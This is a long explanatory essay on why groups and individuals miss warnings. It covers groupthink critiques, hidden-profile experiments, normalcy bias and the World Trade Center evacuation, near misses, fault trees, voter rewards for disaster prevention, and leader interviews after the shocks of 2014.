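| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link in Tetlock and Peterson's model | Seven studies: no effect in two, an effect opposite to the prediction in one, weak or mixed support in four |
| Directive leadership | Among McCauley's best predictors | Support in four studies, mixed results in one |
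| No methodical procedure | Strong link when combined with other structural faults | Support in three studies, no effect in one |
| Insulation | Among McCauley's best predictors | One study, with mixed results |

Directive leadership has the most consistent support, but Aldag and Fuller point out that part of this result is true almost by definition. A group will nearly always consider few alternatives if its leader pushes one option and discourages discussion of others. Flowers's finding about facts is less circular, because a leader could press for a solution and still let members report everything they knew.

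Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that putting friends together for an hour, or telling strangers that they will get along, may not create the loyalty of a president's inner circle. In 1992, Marlene Turner and her colleagues tried harder to create cohesion in some groups by having students discuss their similarities and wear group labels. They also told some groups that a videotape of their discussion would be shown to training classes if they performed poorly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have expected, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. The theory may still be right about cabinets and generals, but nobody has tested them in this way, so its central claim would remain untested.

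The result most damaging to the theory came from Won-Woo Park in 2000. Park tested 23 of its predictions in a role-playing experiment, according to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022). Two held, fourteen showed no significant relationship, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. By chance alone, about one of the 23 tests would be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Nine were, so the conditions Janis identified probably do affect groups, but often not in the way he thought.

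### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also miss a warning without anyone suppressing it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the points. In others, the researchers divided A's good points and B's bad points among the members so that only one person knew each point.

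No member of these groups had reason to prefer A, although together they had all the facts that made A the best choice. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion would not solve this, because the more people know a fact, the more likely it is that someone will mention it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, independently of the others. A fact that one member knows will come up 30% of the time. If all four know it, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Applied to their design, this gives:

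| | Each member knows | The group knows | Expected to come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's good points | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| A's bad points | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B's good points | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B's bad points | 1 | 4 | 1.2 |

B would sound better than A even if every member were honest, the leader were neutral and nobody cared about agreement. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that favor the candidate they already prefer, which would make the bias worse.

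When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the information was divided among members, groups rarely chose the best candidate, Collins notes in *Group deliberation*. This effect has held up much better than groupthink. Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all of it.

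In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed. Related experiments suggest that even if groups shared everything, nearly half would still choose wrongly, because people discount new facts that conflict with what they already prefer.

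In another experiment, reported in *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify a murderer from clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups containing people who knew each other did better when some members had clues that nobody else did. Knowing each other therefore helped in the situation that most resembles an ignored warning, although Janis's view of cohesion implies that it should have been a handicap.

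People with a warning are often in this position. A specialist may be the only person in the room who has seen a test result, and the others may spend the meeting discussing what they all know. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of experts on a research grant panel, who may concentrate on an applicant's track record because everyone understands it. Telling such a panel to criticize its own ideas would be less useful than asking each expert for information the others could not have.

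### Silence and mistaken agreement

Sometimes several people in a group have the same doubt, and each thinks he is the only one. The psychologist Richard Schanck described this in 1932 as pluralistic ignorance, four decades before Janis listed an illusion of unanimity among the symptoms of groupthink. Suppose six of ten committee members doubt a plan, but each will object only after someone else does. The committee passes the plan without dissent, and each doubter leaves more convinced that the others support it.

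People can conform to a group without being close friends with its members. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing the researcher's accomplices unanimously give a wrong answer. Many gave the same wrong answer, even though they had no shared policy to defend.

A leader can reduce such silence by asking everyone for an opinion. Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, in *Complexity and Courage in US Federal Executive Decisionmaking*, cite a 1952 experiment by Norman Maier and Allen Solem on groups in which only one member had the right answer. When the leader actively encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of the groups got the answer right, compared with 36% when the leader did not. Even when someone offers the correct answer, rank can affect whether the group accepts it. In a study of Navy crews, a group was less likely to accept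 a correct answer from its lowest-ranked member than from someone senior.

Schlesinger's description of the Bay of Pigs meetings, a "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus," fits pluralistic ignorance at least as well as groupthink. Janis himself noted that Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had widely differing assumptions about the plan. In *Ships in the Night*, Gleijeses (1995) concluded from declassified documents and interviews with participants that the CIA and the White House mistakenly thought they understood each other. Believing this, they had little reason to check whether they agreed.

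A secret ballot would show whether members have talked themselves out of their doubts, as Janis thought, or are merely keeping quiet, because members who still had doubts would vote against the group's choice.

### Political calculation

Critics who reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using newer documents, oral histories and memoirs found less striving for harmony than Janis did. In their reading, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences and wanted above all to protect their reputations. Kennedy had criticized the previous administration during the 1960 campaign for being passive about Cuba, so canceling an operation against Castro would have been embarrassing, and better discussion would not have changed that.

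Politics can explain why Kennedy approved the invasion after hearing the case against it, which groupthink does not. Schlesinger had objected in a memo to him, and Senator J. William Fulbright had argued against the plan in front of the whole group. But politics does not explain why nobody asked for evidence of an uprising, because a president worried about his reputation had good reason to find out whether the invasion would work.

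The two accounts also suggest different remedies. Outside experts and open debate might help a group that has stopped thinking critically, but they would do little to sway a president who understands the risks and would rather take them than look weak.

### Why the word survives

Aldag and Fuller counted more than 700 citations of Janis between January 1989 and June 1992. Yet according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, fewer than two dozen studies examined the phenomenon itself between 1972 and 1998. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, found it odd that a warning about conformity owed its success to conformity.

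The idea of groupthink is appealing partly because it makes a good story, as Aldag says, and partly because it is vague. People use the word for Janis's whole causal chain, for the bad habits of close groups, or simply for too much agreement. Some use it for whatever a group did before a bad decision, which makes the explanation impossible to disprove. Dominic Cummings, a former British government adviser, used the word 15 times in evidence to Parliament about COVID-19.

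The groupthink explanation also suits official inquiries. They usually start from a bad outcome and a set of minutes with few objections. Groupthink would produce that evidence, but the other explanations would also account for it. The term probably also appeals because it spreads the blame over a whole group without accusing anyone of lying or negligence.

Warwick Business School reports that a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee accused it of groupthink after inflation reached 11.1% in 2022. The accusation may be fair if it means that members thought too much alike. But the Bank publishes each member's vote, which would make an illusion of unanimity hard to maintain, and a shared forecast can be wrong because the evidence available to everyone was misleading.

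In 1989, Janis wrote that a few symptoms were not enough to diagnose groupthink, and that an investigator should look for practically all of them, along with the conditions that lead to it and the defects in decision-making that result. Even that evidence would not rule out the rival explanations. The investigator would also need to know what members privately believed at the time, preferably from diaries or memos written before the outcome, and whether anyone at the meeting had the crucial facts. Comparing the meeting with others by the same group that led to good outcomes would also help, since short discussions and deference to the chair may be normal for that group.

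By that standard, the *Challenger* teleconference is a doubtful case, although Esser counts it among ten confirmed ones. Thiokol's engineers argued openly against the launch, so nobody on their side could have believed the group was unanimous. Stanley Reinartz did act somewhat like a mindguard when he kept their concern from the next level of management. But the managers had the authority to overrule the engineers, so they did not need an illusion of agreement.

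## Normalcy bias and how people respond to warnings

Most of the groups in Janis's cases met far from the danger they were discussing. Disaster researchers study people close to danger, such as office workers who smell smoke or families who hear a flood warning. Many of these researchers attribute slow responses to normalcy bias, the tendency to interpret signs of danger as ordinary and expect things to go on as before. People with this bias notice the signs but believe a disaster is unlikely.

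*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) credits the definition of normalcy bias to Okabe and Mikami. *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy Bias and the Effectiveness of Disaster Information"; Osanai, 2014) traces the term's use in Japanese disaster work to Osamu Hiroi, a University of Tokyo professor, around 1990.

Osanai describes normalcy bias as a defense against stress, since people who can't remove a threat can at least believe that it isn't real. Kinateder and colleagues instead emphasize mental shortcuts. Most fire alarms do not mean a fire, so people who assume that the latest one is a drill are usually right. A more specific warning should help people who rely on experience, but it may do little for people who are trying not to think about the danger.

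### The smoke-filled room

The best-known experiment on the subject tested how other people affect a person's judgment of danger. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, white smoke began to enter through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror. If nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, when it filled the room, they ended the session.

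Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) left to report the smoke. Ten others each sat with two of the researchers' accomplices, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working. In the third version, ordinary students sat in groups of three, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%). If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

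The students who stayed in the smoky room told the researchers they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been excusing themselves, but their answers suggest that they had misjudged the danger and were not simply leaving it to someone else. Central New Mexico Community College's psychology textbook offers a different explanation, suggesting that people in a group unconsciously count on the others to act.

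Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that the smoke means fire. He assumes that each of the other two would look calm 80% of the time if the smoke were harmless, but only 20% of the time in a fire. Seeing two calm faces should then lower his estimate to under 3%. His reasoning is sound if the others have judged the smoke for themselves. But if they are hiding their worry while they watch him, they would look calm whether or not there was a fire, and his estimate should stay at 30%. If he hides his own worry, he misleads them in the same way.

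The experiment involved only 58 students, in a university building where they could expect somebody to be in charge. But the gap between 75% and 10% is too large to put down to chance, and because the researchers controlled who sat with whom, they could show that the other people in the room caused it.

### How people respond to real warnings

Outside the laboratory, people who receive a warning usually look for confirmation before they act. Mileti and Peek (2000), writing about emergencies at nuclear power plants, describe how people revise their view of the danger as new information arrives. They argue that the way officials communicate a warning strongly affects how much risk people see.

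Kinateder and colleagues describe a model in which a person who notices a possible threat works through five questions: whether it is real, whether they need protection, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to act now. Normalcy bias mainly concerns the first two. Someone who believes there is a fire but can't find a clear staircase may take just as long to leave, but for a different reason.

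Kinateder and colleagues summarize a survey of 777 people in areas at risk of hurricanes that shows this mixture. It found that 58% had stayed put despite a severe threat. Some had not thought the hurricane was serious, which could be normalcy bias. Others thought their homes were as safe as anywhere else, a judgment about the alternatives that may have been correct. Others had avoided thinking about the hurricane, which is closest to Osanai's defense against stress.

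People also hesitate when they expect an emergency. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in which a bus stopped inside a tunnel and artificial smoke began to surround it. The passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment, but not that there would be smoke. They talked about the smoke and stayed in their seats. When a siren started, they became alarmed but still did not get up. The first nine left only after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest exit, 14 seconds after the siren began, and the next few stood up 23 seconds later. They could hardly have thought this was an ordinary bus ride, but they seem to have been waiting for an instruction, perhaps because they trusted the researchers to keep them safe.

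Other people's behavior can also bring evacuees back too early. On July 30, 2025, an earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia's Far East, set off tsunami warnings in Japan, although it was too far away for residents there to feel. *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (Hasegawa and Takabatake, 2026) surveyed residents of Shingu City and found that they relied heavily on their own judgment and on social cues, and less on official clearance, when deciding to return home.

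### The World Trade Center

Much better measurements of delay come from the evacuation of the World Trade Center's two towers during the attack on September 11, 2001. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, investigated the evacuation and interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, about 400 from each tower, chosen at random from lists of people with badges (NIST, 2005). The table shows how long they took to leave their floor after first noticing that something was wrong.

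| Starting floor | A quarter had left | Half had left | Three-quarters had left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North tower, up to 42 | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 5.7 min |
| North tower, 43–76 | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 4.8 min |
| North tower, 77–91 | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | 7.4 min |
| South tower, up to 42 | 1 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6.3 min |
| South tower, 43–76 | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | 7.1 min |

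The table omits the top of the south tower because most people there who waited too long died, and NIST could interview only survivors. The problem is much smaller for the north tower below the 92nd floor, where all but 1% or 2% of the occupants survived. (Nobody above the 91st floor could get out.)

In the north tower of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, the people closest to the impact took longest to leave, although they had seen the most smoke and damage. NIST's statistical model suggests that people on higher floors took longer because they encountered more signs of danger, which led them to spend time looking for more information. Treating danger as normal would not by itself explain this pattern, because the people who saw the most danger should then have left first. Before leaving, 70% of the tower's survivors talked to others, 46% gathered belongings and 30% helped someone.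 Only 3% continued working. Of the 28% who sought more information, 43% could not find it.

Survivors underestimated the danger at first. Only 41% of those in the north tower thought their own lives were at risk when they first noticed something, though an airliner had just hit the building. The figure rose to 52% before they reached the stairs. Most people below the impact survived, so a low estimate of the danger was fairly accurate for them, but few of them could have known that the tower would stand for another 102 minutes.

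A few minutes' delay mattered more in the south tower, where people had 16 minutes before the second airliner hit. About three-quarters of those above the 78th floor used the time to get below the point of impact. Around 9:00, three minutes before the second crash, a public announcement told occupants that their building was secure and asked them to return to their offices. Many survivors later said it had hindered their evacuation. Anyone who turned back after hearing it was trusting the people responsible for the building rather than ignoring a warning.

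### Bias or a reasonable search

In *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009), the psychologist Katsuya Yamori argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, and that it develops afterward, as they try to make sense of what happened. On this view, a resident who spent ten minutes phoning neighbors was trying to find out what was going on, and people saw the delay as bias only after the water arrived. This resembles hindsight bias, except that an observer misjudges the person's state of mind as well as the odds.

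Much of the evidence is open to this objection. *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido* (Miyamura and Tanaka, 2016) compared questionnaires from just after Japan's 2011 earthquake with others from 2014 and concluded that normalcy bias was holding residents back. Questionnaires can show that people are less concerned than experts would like, but not what they would think during an alert. NIST's interviews have a similar weakness, since the agency did not start collecting survivors' accounts until two years after the attack.

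A low evacuation rate does not prove normalcy bias. Osanai reports that over about five years, only 1% to 2% of people evacuated after landslide warnings that their lives were in danger, and he considers normalcy bias one possible explanation. Whether they were wrong to stay depends on how precise the warnings were. Suppose someone dislikes a night in a shelter as much as losing $100 and values his life at $10 million. Leaving is worthwhile if staying carries more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The risk is below that threshold if a warning covers 200,000 people and one dies, but it could be far above it if the warning covers only one steep valley.

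Experience of past floods can mislead people. Someone who has sat through several harmless floods has evidence about small floods but little about a much larger one. *Negative Impact of Prior Disaster Experience on Evacuation*, by Nakamura, Nakamori and Hoshina, examines this problem in the floods that followed a typhoon in Japan in October 2019, when rivers broke through their levees in 140 places.

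If normalcy bias caused the delays at the World Trade Center, people who saw less danger should have left later. Kinateder and colleagues compare studies with mixed results. In a survey of 1,444 occupants, those who thought the situation was serious had almost four times the odds of leaving promptly. A survey of 1,139 occupants also linked lower perceived risk to longer delays. But an analysis of NIST's 803 interviews found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay. A study of 240 occupants found that perceiving a high risk predicted leaving early, but perceiving a low risk did not predict leaving late. All these studies relied on people's memories of how much danger they had felt.

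Popular accounts make more confident claims. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* cites "disaster psychology" for the claim that 70% to 80% of people are stunned when disaster strikes and only about 10% act properly at once. It recommends drills to prevent delays due to normalcy bias. But a stunned person may be fully aware of the danger, so even a correct figure would not measure normalcy bias. The claim also fits poorly with the north tower, where half the survivors from the lower and middle floors had left within three minutes, though a sample of survivors can't show how people behave in disasters generally.

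People can stay calm in a disaster while believing they are in danger, though their calm is sometimes taken as evidence that they do not grasp the danger. Sociologists have found since the 1950s that mass panic in disasters is rare and that people mostly stay orderly and help each other. About half the survivors from the north tower thought their lives were at risk before they entered the stairs, and most still went down in good order.

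The term "normalcy bias" fits best when someone has strong evidence of danger and explains it away. NIST interviewed a person from a floor in the 60s of the north tower who noticed after the impact that a fax had not gone through. This person felt safe because of documentaries about the building and "went back to the fax machine." A fire warden in the south tower also delayed, but does not seem to have thought that the day was still normal. The warden started down the stairs, remembered the duty to check the floor, and took an elevator back up.

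### From individuals to organizations

Writers often apply the term "normalcy bias" to whole organizations and societies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Normalcy bias*, defines it as a refusal to plan for or react to a disaster that has never happened before. One of its examples is a society that stops the regular minor floods and then builds on the flood plain. This does happen, but it could happen even if everyone fully understood the risk, because a developer can sell the houses and leave before a major flood, and a mayor may want the tax revenue.

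Organizations probably also treat other people's calm as a sign of safety. Banks that see their competitors still lending may conclude that the loans are safe, while the competitors draw the same conclusion from them. This would help explain the herding described in Besley and Hennessy's letter to the Queen. The effect may be weaker than in the smoke-filled room if the other banks have done their own analysis, because their calm is then real evidence. If staff at those banks also keep quiet in meetings, the effect may be stronger.

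Organizations also wait for confirmation, but over years rather than minutes. Unlike an office worker who smells smoke, an organization can pay someone to investigate and set a deadline for the answer. But the office worker sees the smoke thicken, which usually confirms the danger. TEPCO's managers had no such evidence while they waited for engineers to review the tsunami estimate, because the basement at Fukushima was as dry in 2010 as in 2008.

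There is little direct evidence that organizations themselves expect things to go on as before. The evacuation studies measured what individuals did in the first minutes of an emergency, often amid physical signs of danger, and did not track an organization's expectations over months. Normalization of deviance is a different process, because the shuttle engineers had recorded the damaged seals as a problem before they came to accept them. To show normalcy bias in an organization, a researcher would need records of what members privately believed at the time, as they would to show groupthink.

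The September 11 evacuation also involved an organizational failure that can be explained without normalcy bias. At 8:49, a caller from Morgan Stanley, a bank with offices in the south tower, asked the Port Authority Police whether to leave, and an officer advised everyone to get out. Four minutes later, a caller on the 95th floor of the same tower got the same advice. The police were already giving the right advice more than ten minutes before the second airliner hit, but the announcement at 9:00 still sent people back to their offices.

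## Experiments on rare events, near misses and prevention

A manager deciding whether to pay for flood protection usually has only a written estimate of the danger and a memory of many years without a flood. Psychologists have tested how people weigh the two, and political scientists have tested whether voters reward leaders who spend on prevention.

### Learning from experience

A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterward. A doctor can read the same figure, but has probably given the vaccine for years without seeing one. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) used this example to ask whether people treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it.

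In one experiment, 100 students in Israel chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to find out what it paid, before making a single choice that counted. In the problem most like a disaster, the options were a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

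The students with buttons pressed them a median of only 15 times in total, or about seven times per button, and someone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. On this problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than the odds predict, and all 12 gambled, compared with only 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results. Across the six problems, what they saw in the second half of their presses predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

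Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that these students had simply drawn unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Showing managers a longer record should solve the problem if poor samples are the only cause, but it will help less if people also discount rare events they have seen.

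Managers' careers also give them poor samples of rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 82% of managers (0.99²⁰) will work for twenty years without seeing one, and judging by their own records they would put the risk at zero. Another 17% will see exactly one and would put the risk at 5% a year, which is five times too high. Pooling records would help, because twenty such managers at similar sites, far enough apart not to share disasters, have 400 years of experience between them and a 98% chance that at least one of them has seen the event.

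A written warning does not reliably keep people cautious after years without an accident. Reading the odds makes people cautious at first, but the caution fades as they choose repeatedly and see the results. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people start by preferring the certain loss and switch to the gamble within about five rounds. Managers face a similar choice every year when they decide whether to accept the certain loss of a safety budget or risk a rare accident.

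### Near misses

Near misses show people dangers that their records would otherwise leave out, but when shuttle boosters came back with damaged seals, NASA staff were mostly reassured. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that managers learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because they count near misses as successes and then feel safer. If so, a manager who skips a safety check and escapes by luck will look about as competent as one whose project was never in danger, and much more competent than one who made the same decision and was unlucky.

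Dillon and Tinsley distinguished the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate. In their second experiment, all participants received data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin developed the idea in a later paper, finding that people who interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate the danger the next time and make riskier decisions. Schneier (2015) quotes the paper's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

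Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes justified. Suppose a factory manager thinks that a valve has either a 2% or a 20% chance of sticking in any year, and that a stuck valve has either a 10% or a 50% chance of causing an explosion. If she considers the two values in each pair equally likely, the yearly risk of an explosion is 11% × 30%, or 3.3%. Then the valve sticks and nothing explodes. The lack of an explosion should lower her estimate of the chance that a stuck valve causes one from 30% to about 24%. But the sticking should raise her estimate of the yearly chance that the valve sticks from 11% to about 18%, so the overall risk rises to about 4.5%. If she considers only the lack of an explosion, she will put the risk at 2.7%. She would be right to feel safer only if she had already known how often the valve sticks.

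Near misses can make people either more or less willing to take risks, as the title of a 2012 paper by Tinsley and her colleagues indicates, "How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making." *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from the industrial hygiene association AIHA, therefore oversimplifies when it calls the research "unequivocal" that near misses are much more likely to reassure people than to alarm them. Someone who thinks of the event as a disaster that almost happened has a reason to become more careful. The wording of an incident report may therefore matter, since the same night could be described as "the flood barrier held" or "the water stopped two inches from the top."

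### What a list leaves out

Many organizations judge danger using a list, such as a risk register or a diagram of the ways a machine can fail. In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a list is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment.

Students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch of a fault tree, a branching chart of causes, for a car that will not start. Some saw the full version, which had six main branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems." Others saw a version with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned that the categories were probably incomplete. If people had allowed for the missing causes, they would have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "other." The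 researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened chart | Missing branches | "Other" on the full chart | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | Actual "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
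| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students greatly underestimated how likely the missing causes were, though they did not treat them as impossible. In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else, but their own figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other," while the students moved about 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

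The students also had some reason to trust the chart, since people who draw one usually include the main causes. The same trust is risky in an organization where the people who wrote the list had blind spots. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Someone could have listed the failure of each system separately and still missed the fire, much as two hospital committees could plan separately for a flood and a blackout.

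### Whether voters reward prevention

A leader who judges a danger correctly may still do little about it if prevention brings no reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward prevention by comparing federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted relief and preparedness spending in the three years before each election. Their model compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings in the vote. It also controlled for each county's previous vote, because presidents send more relief to counties that already support them.

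Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

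Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness spending. Counties that received 1% more of this spending over two election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Since damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, about $6.7 million in spending prevented $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including the benefits in later cycles, after allowing for interest and wear, raises the total to about $15 per dollar.

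These figures are less precise than they look. The statistical error in the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar for a single cycle, although even the bottom of that range is above the break-even point. The figures are also averages, so if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next one would save less.

Voters may have been rewarding money they received personally rather than relief in general. When Healy and Malhotra split the spending by type, only direct payments to individuals won votes. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Delay does not obviously explain the indifference to preparedness, because voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, by Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, examines a program in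 Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages. As the title indicates, voters can reward prevention, and this program gave households something they could use.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Participants also rated imaginary governors running for reelection, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The preference for prevention was still strong in a second survey in 2023, after concern about COVID-19 had declined.

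Survey respondents can endorse prevention without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes. They found eleven general-election referendums that state legislatures had put to voters solely on disaster prevention. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on general-election ballots. With eleven cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum, but the result shows that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly.

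The two studies conflict less than the second suggests. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had done. In an ordinary election, voters hear about relief because it follows a disaster that is in the news, but few know what their county received for flood control. They may value prevention and still fail to reward it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Short told Georgia Tech, in *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), that officials who expect voters to punish or ignore such spending are wrong. The election results support his claim about punishment, since presidents did not clearly lose votes over preparedness spending, but they don't show that voters reward it.

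According to the estimates, a president who spent $100 million on preparedness would prevent about $1.5 billion in damage but win no votes, while spending it on relief would win about 3,700 votes. A president could therefore choose relief without misjudging the danger. More training in how to think about rare events would not change that decision, but publicity for prevention might. Company managers answer to directors and shareholders instead of voters, so the size of the effect may be quite different for them.

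### Dangers that people overrate

People also overestimate some rare dangers. Slovic and colleagues report studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Tornadoes killed 99 people and lightning killed 107, but the average estimates were 564 and 91. Two newspapers ran 21 articles about tornado deaths and one about a lightning death in the months that researchers sampled from a year of issues. Participants also thought homicide and strokes killed about the same number of people, but strokes killed about 11 times as many.

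News coverage and people's estimates matched closely across all 41 causes of death, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. This does not prove that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already fear. But as in the experiments with buttons, people seem to judge a danger by the examples they have met. They tend to underrate it if they have met none, in life or in the news, and to overrate it if they have just met a dramatic one. The same person can do both in turn. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade, although the danger has not fallen.

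Governments can cut preparation for one kind of disaster while spending more on another. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, grants to fire departments, mostly related to terrorism, raised total preparedness spending from $1.75 to $3.55. They attribute the fall to a shift in priorities after September 11. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. One hurricane can't show that the cuts were a mistake, but the estimated return of about $7 per dollar spent on preparedness was based entirely on earlier disasters.

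## Interviews with senior leaders after the shocks of 2014 onward

In 2015, two British journalists, Nik Gowing and Chris Langdon, set out to ask leaders what they believed kept them from preparing for shocks. Gowing had presented the news on the BBC's international channel for 18 years, and Langdon had produced television news before running the Oxford Research Group, which works on conflict. Their 2016 interim report, *Thinking the Unthinkable*, drew on sixty confidential interviews with people at or near the top of companies and governments. They concluded that leaders often had enough information to expect the shocks of the previous two years but preferred not to confront it.

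### Sixty confidential interviews

Gowing and Langdon began the study for a leadership program that marked fifty years since Winston Churchill's death. They first considered a panel but decided senior people would not speak frankly in front of their peers. They offered one-on-one meetings of up to 90 minutes and promised not to reveal that a meeting had taken place. They hoped fifteen people would agree, but between February and July 2015 they interviewed sixty, including chief executives, board chairs, former ministers, officials and diplomats.

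Gowing and Langdon let each interviewee talk about the pressures of the job for about the first half hour. They usually waited until the last third of the meeting to share their interim findings and ask whether the person agreed. The transcripts ran to more than 1,600 pages. Gowing and Langdon picked out nine words and phrases that interviewees kept repeating when asked why it is so hard to think the unthinkable.

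Readers cannot check that last step because the report does not give the number of people who declined, the split between business and government, how many of the sixty used each phrase, or how the transcripts were sorted. "A majority" of interviewees could mean 31 people or 55. Anonymity was a good reason to withhold names, but counts would not have identified anyone.

The events of 2014 prompted the study, and the authors added those of 2015 as they went along.

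| Event | Earlier warning described in the report |
|---|---|
| Russia seizes Crimea, early 2014 | Intelligence agencies in NATO countries that saw ominous signs did not share them in a form allies could act on |
| Ebola spreads in West Africa, 2014 | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned the World Health Organization, which rejected the warning |
| Islamic State captures Mosul, June 2014 | None specified |
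| Oil prices fall by 60%, from June 2014 | None specified |
| Hackers attack Sony Pictures, November 2014 | None specified |
| Refugees and migrants reach Europe in very large numbers, 2015 | The UN's refugee agency warned of the danger |
| Investigators discover Volkswagen's cheating on diesel tests, 2015 | The company had designed the deception itself |

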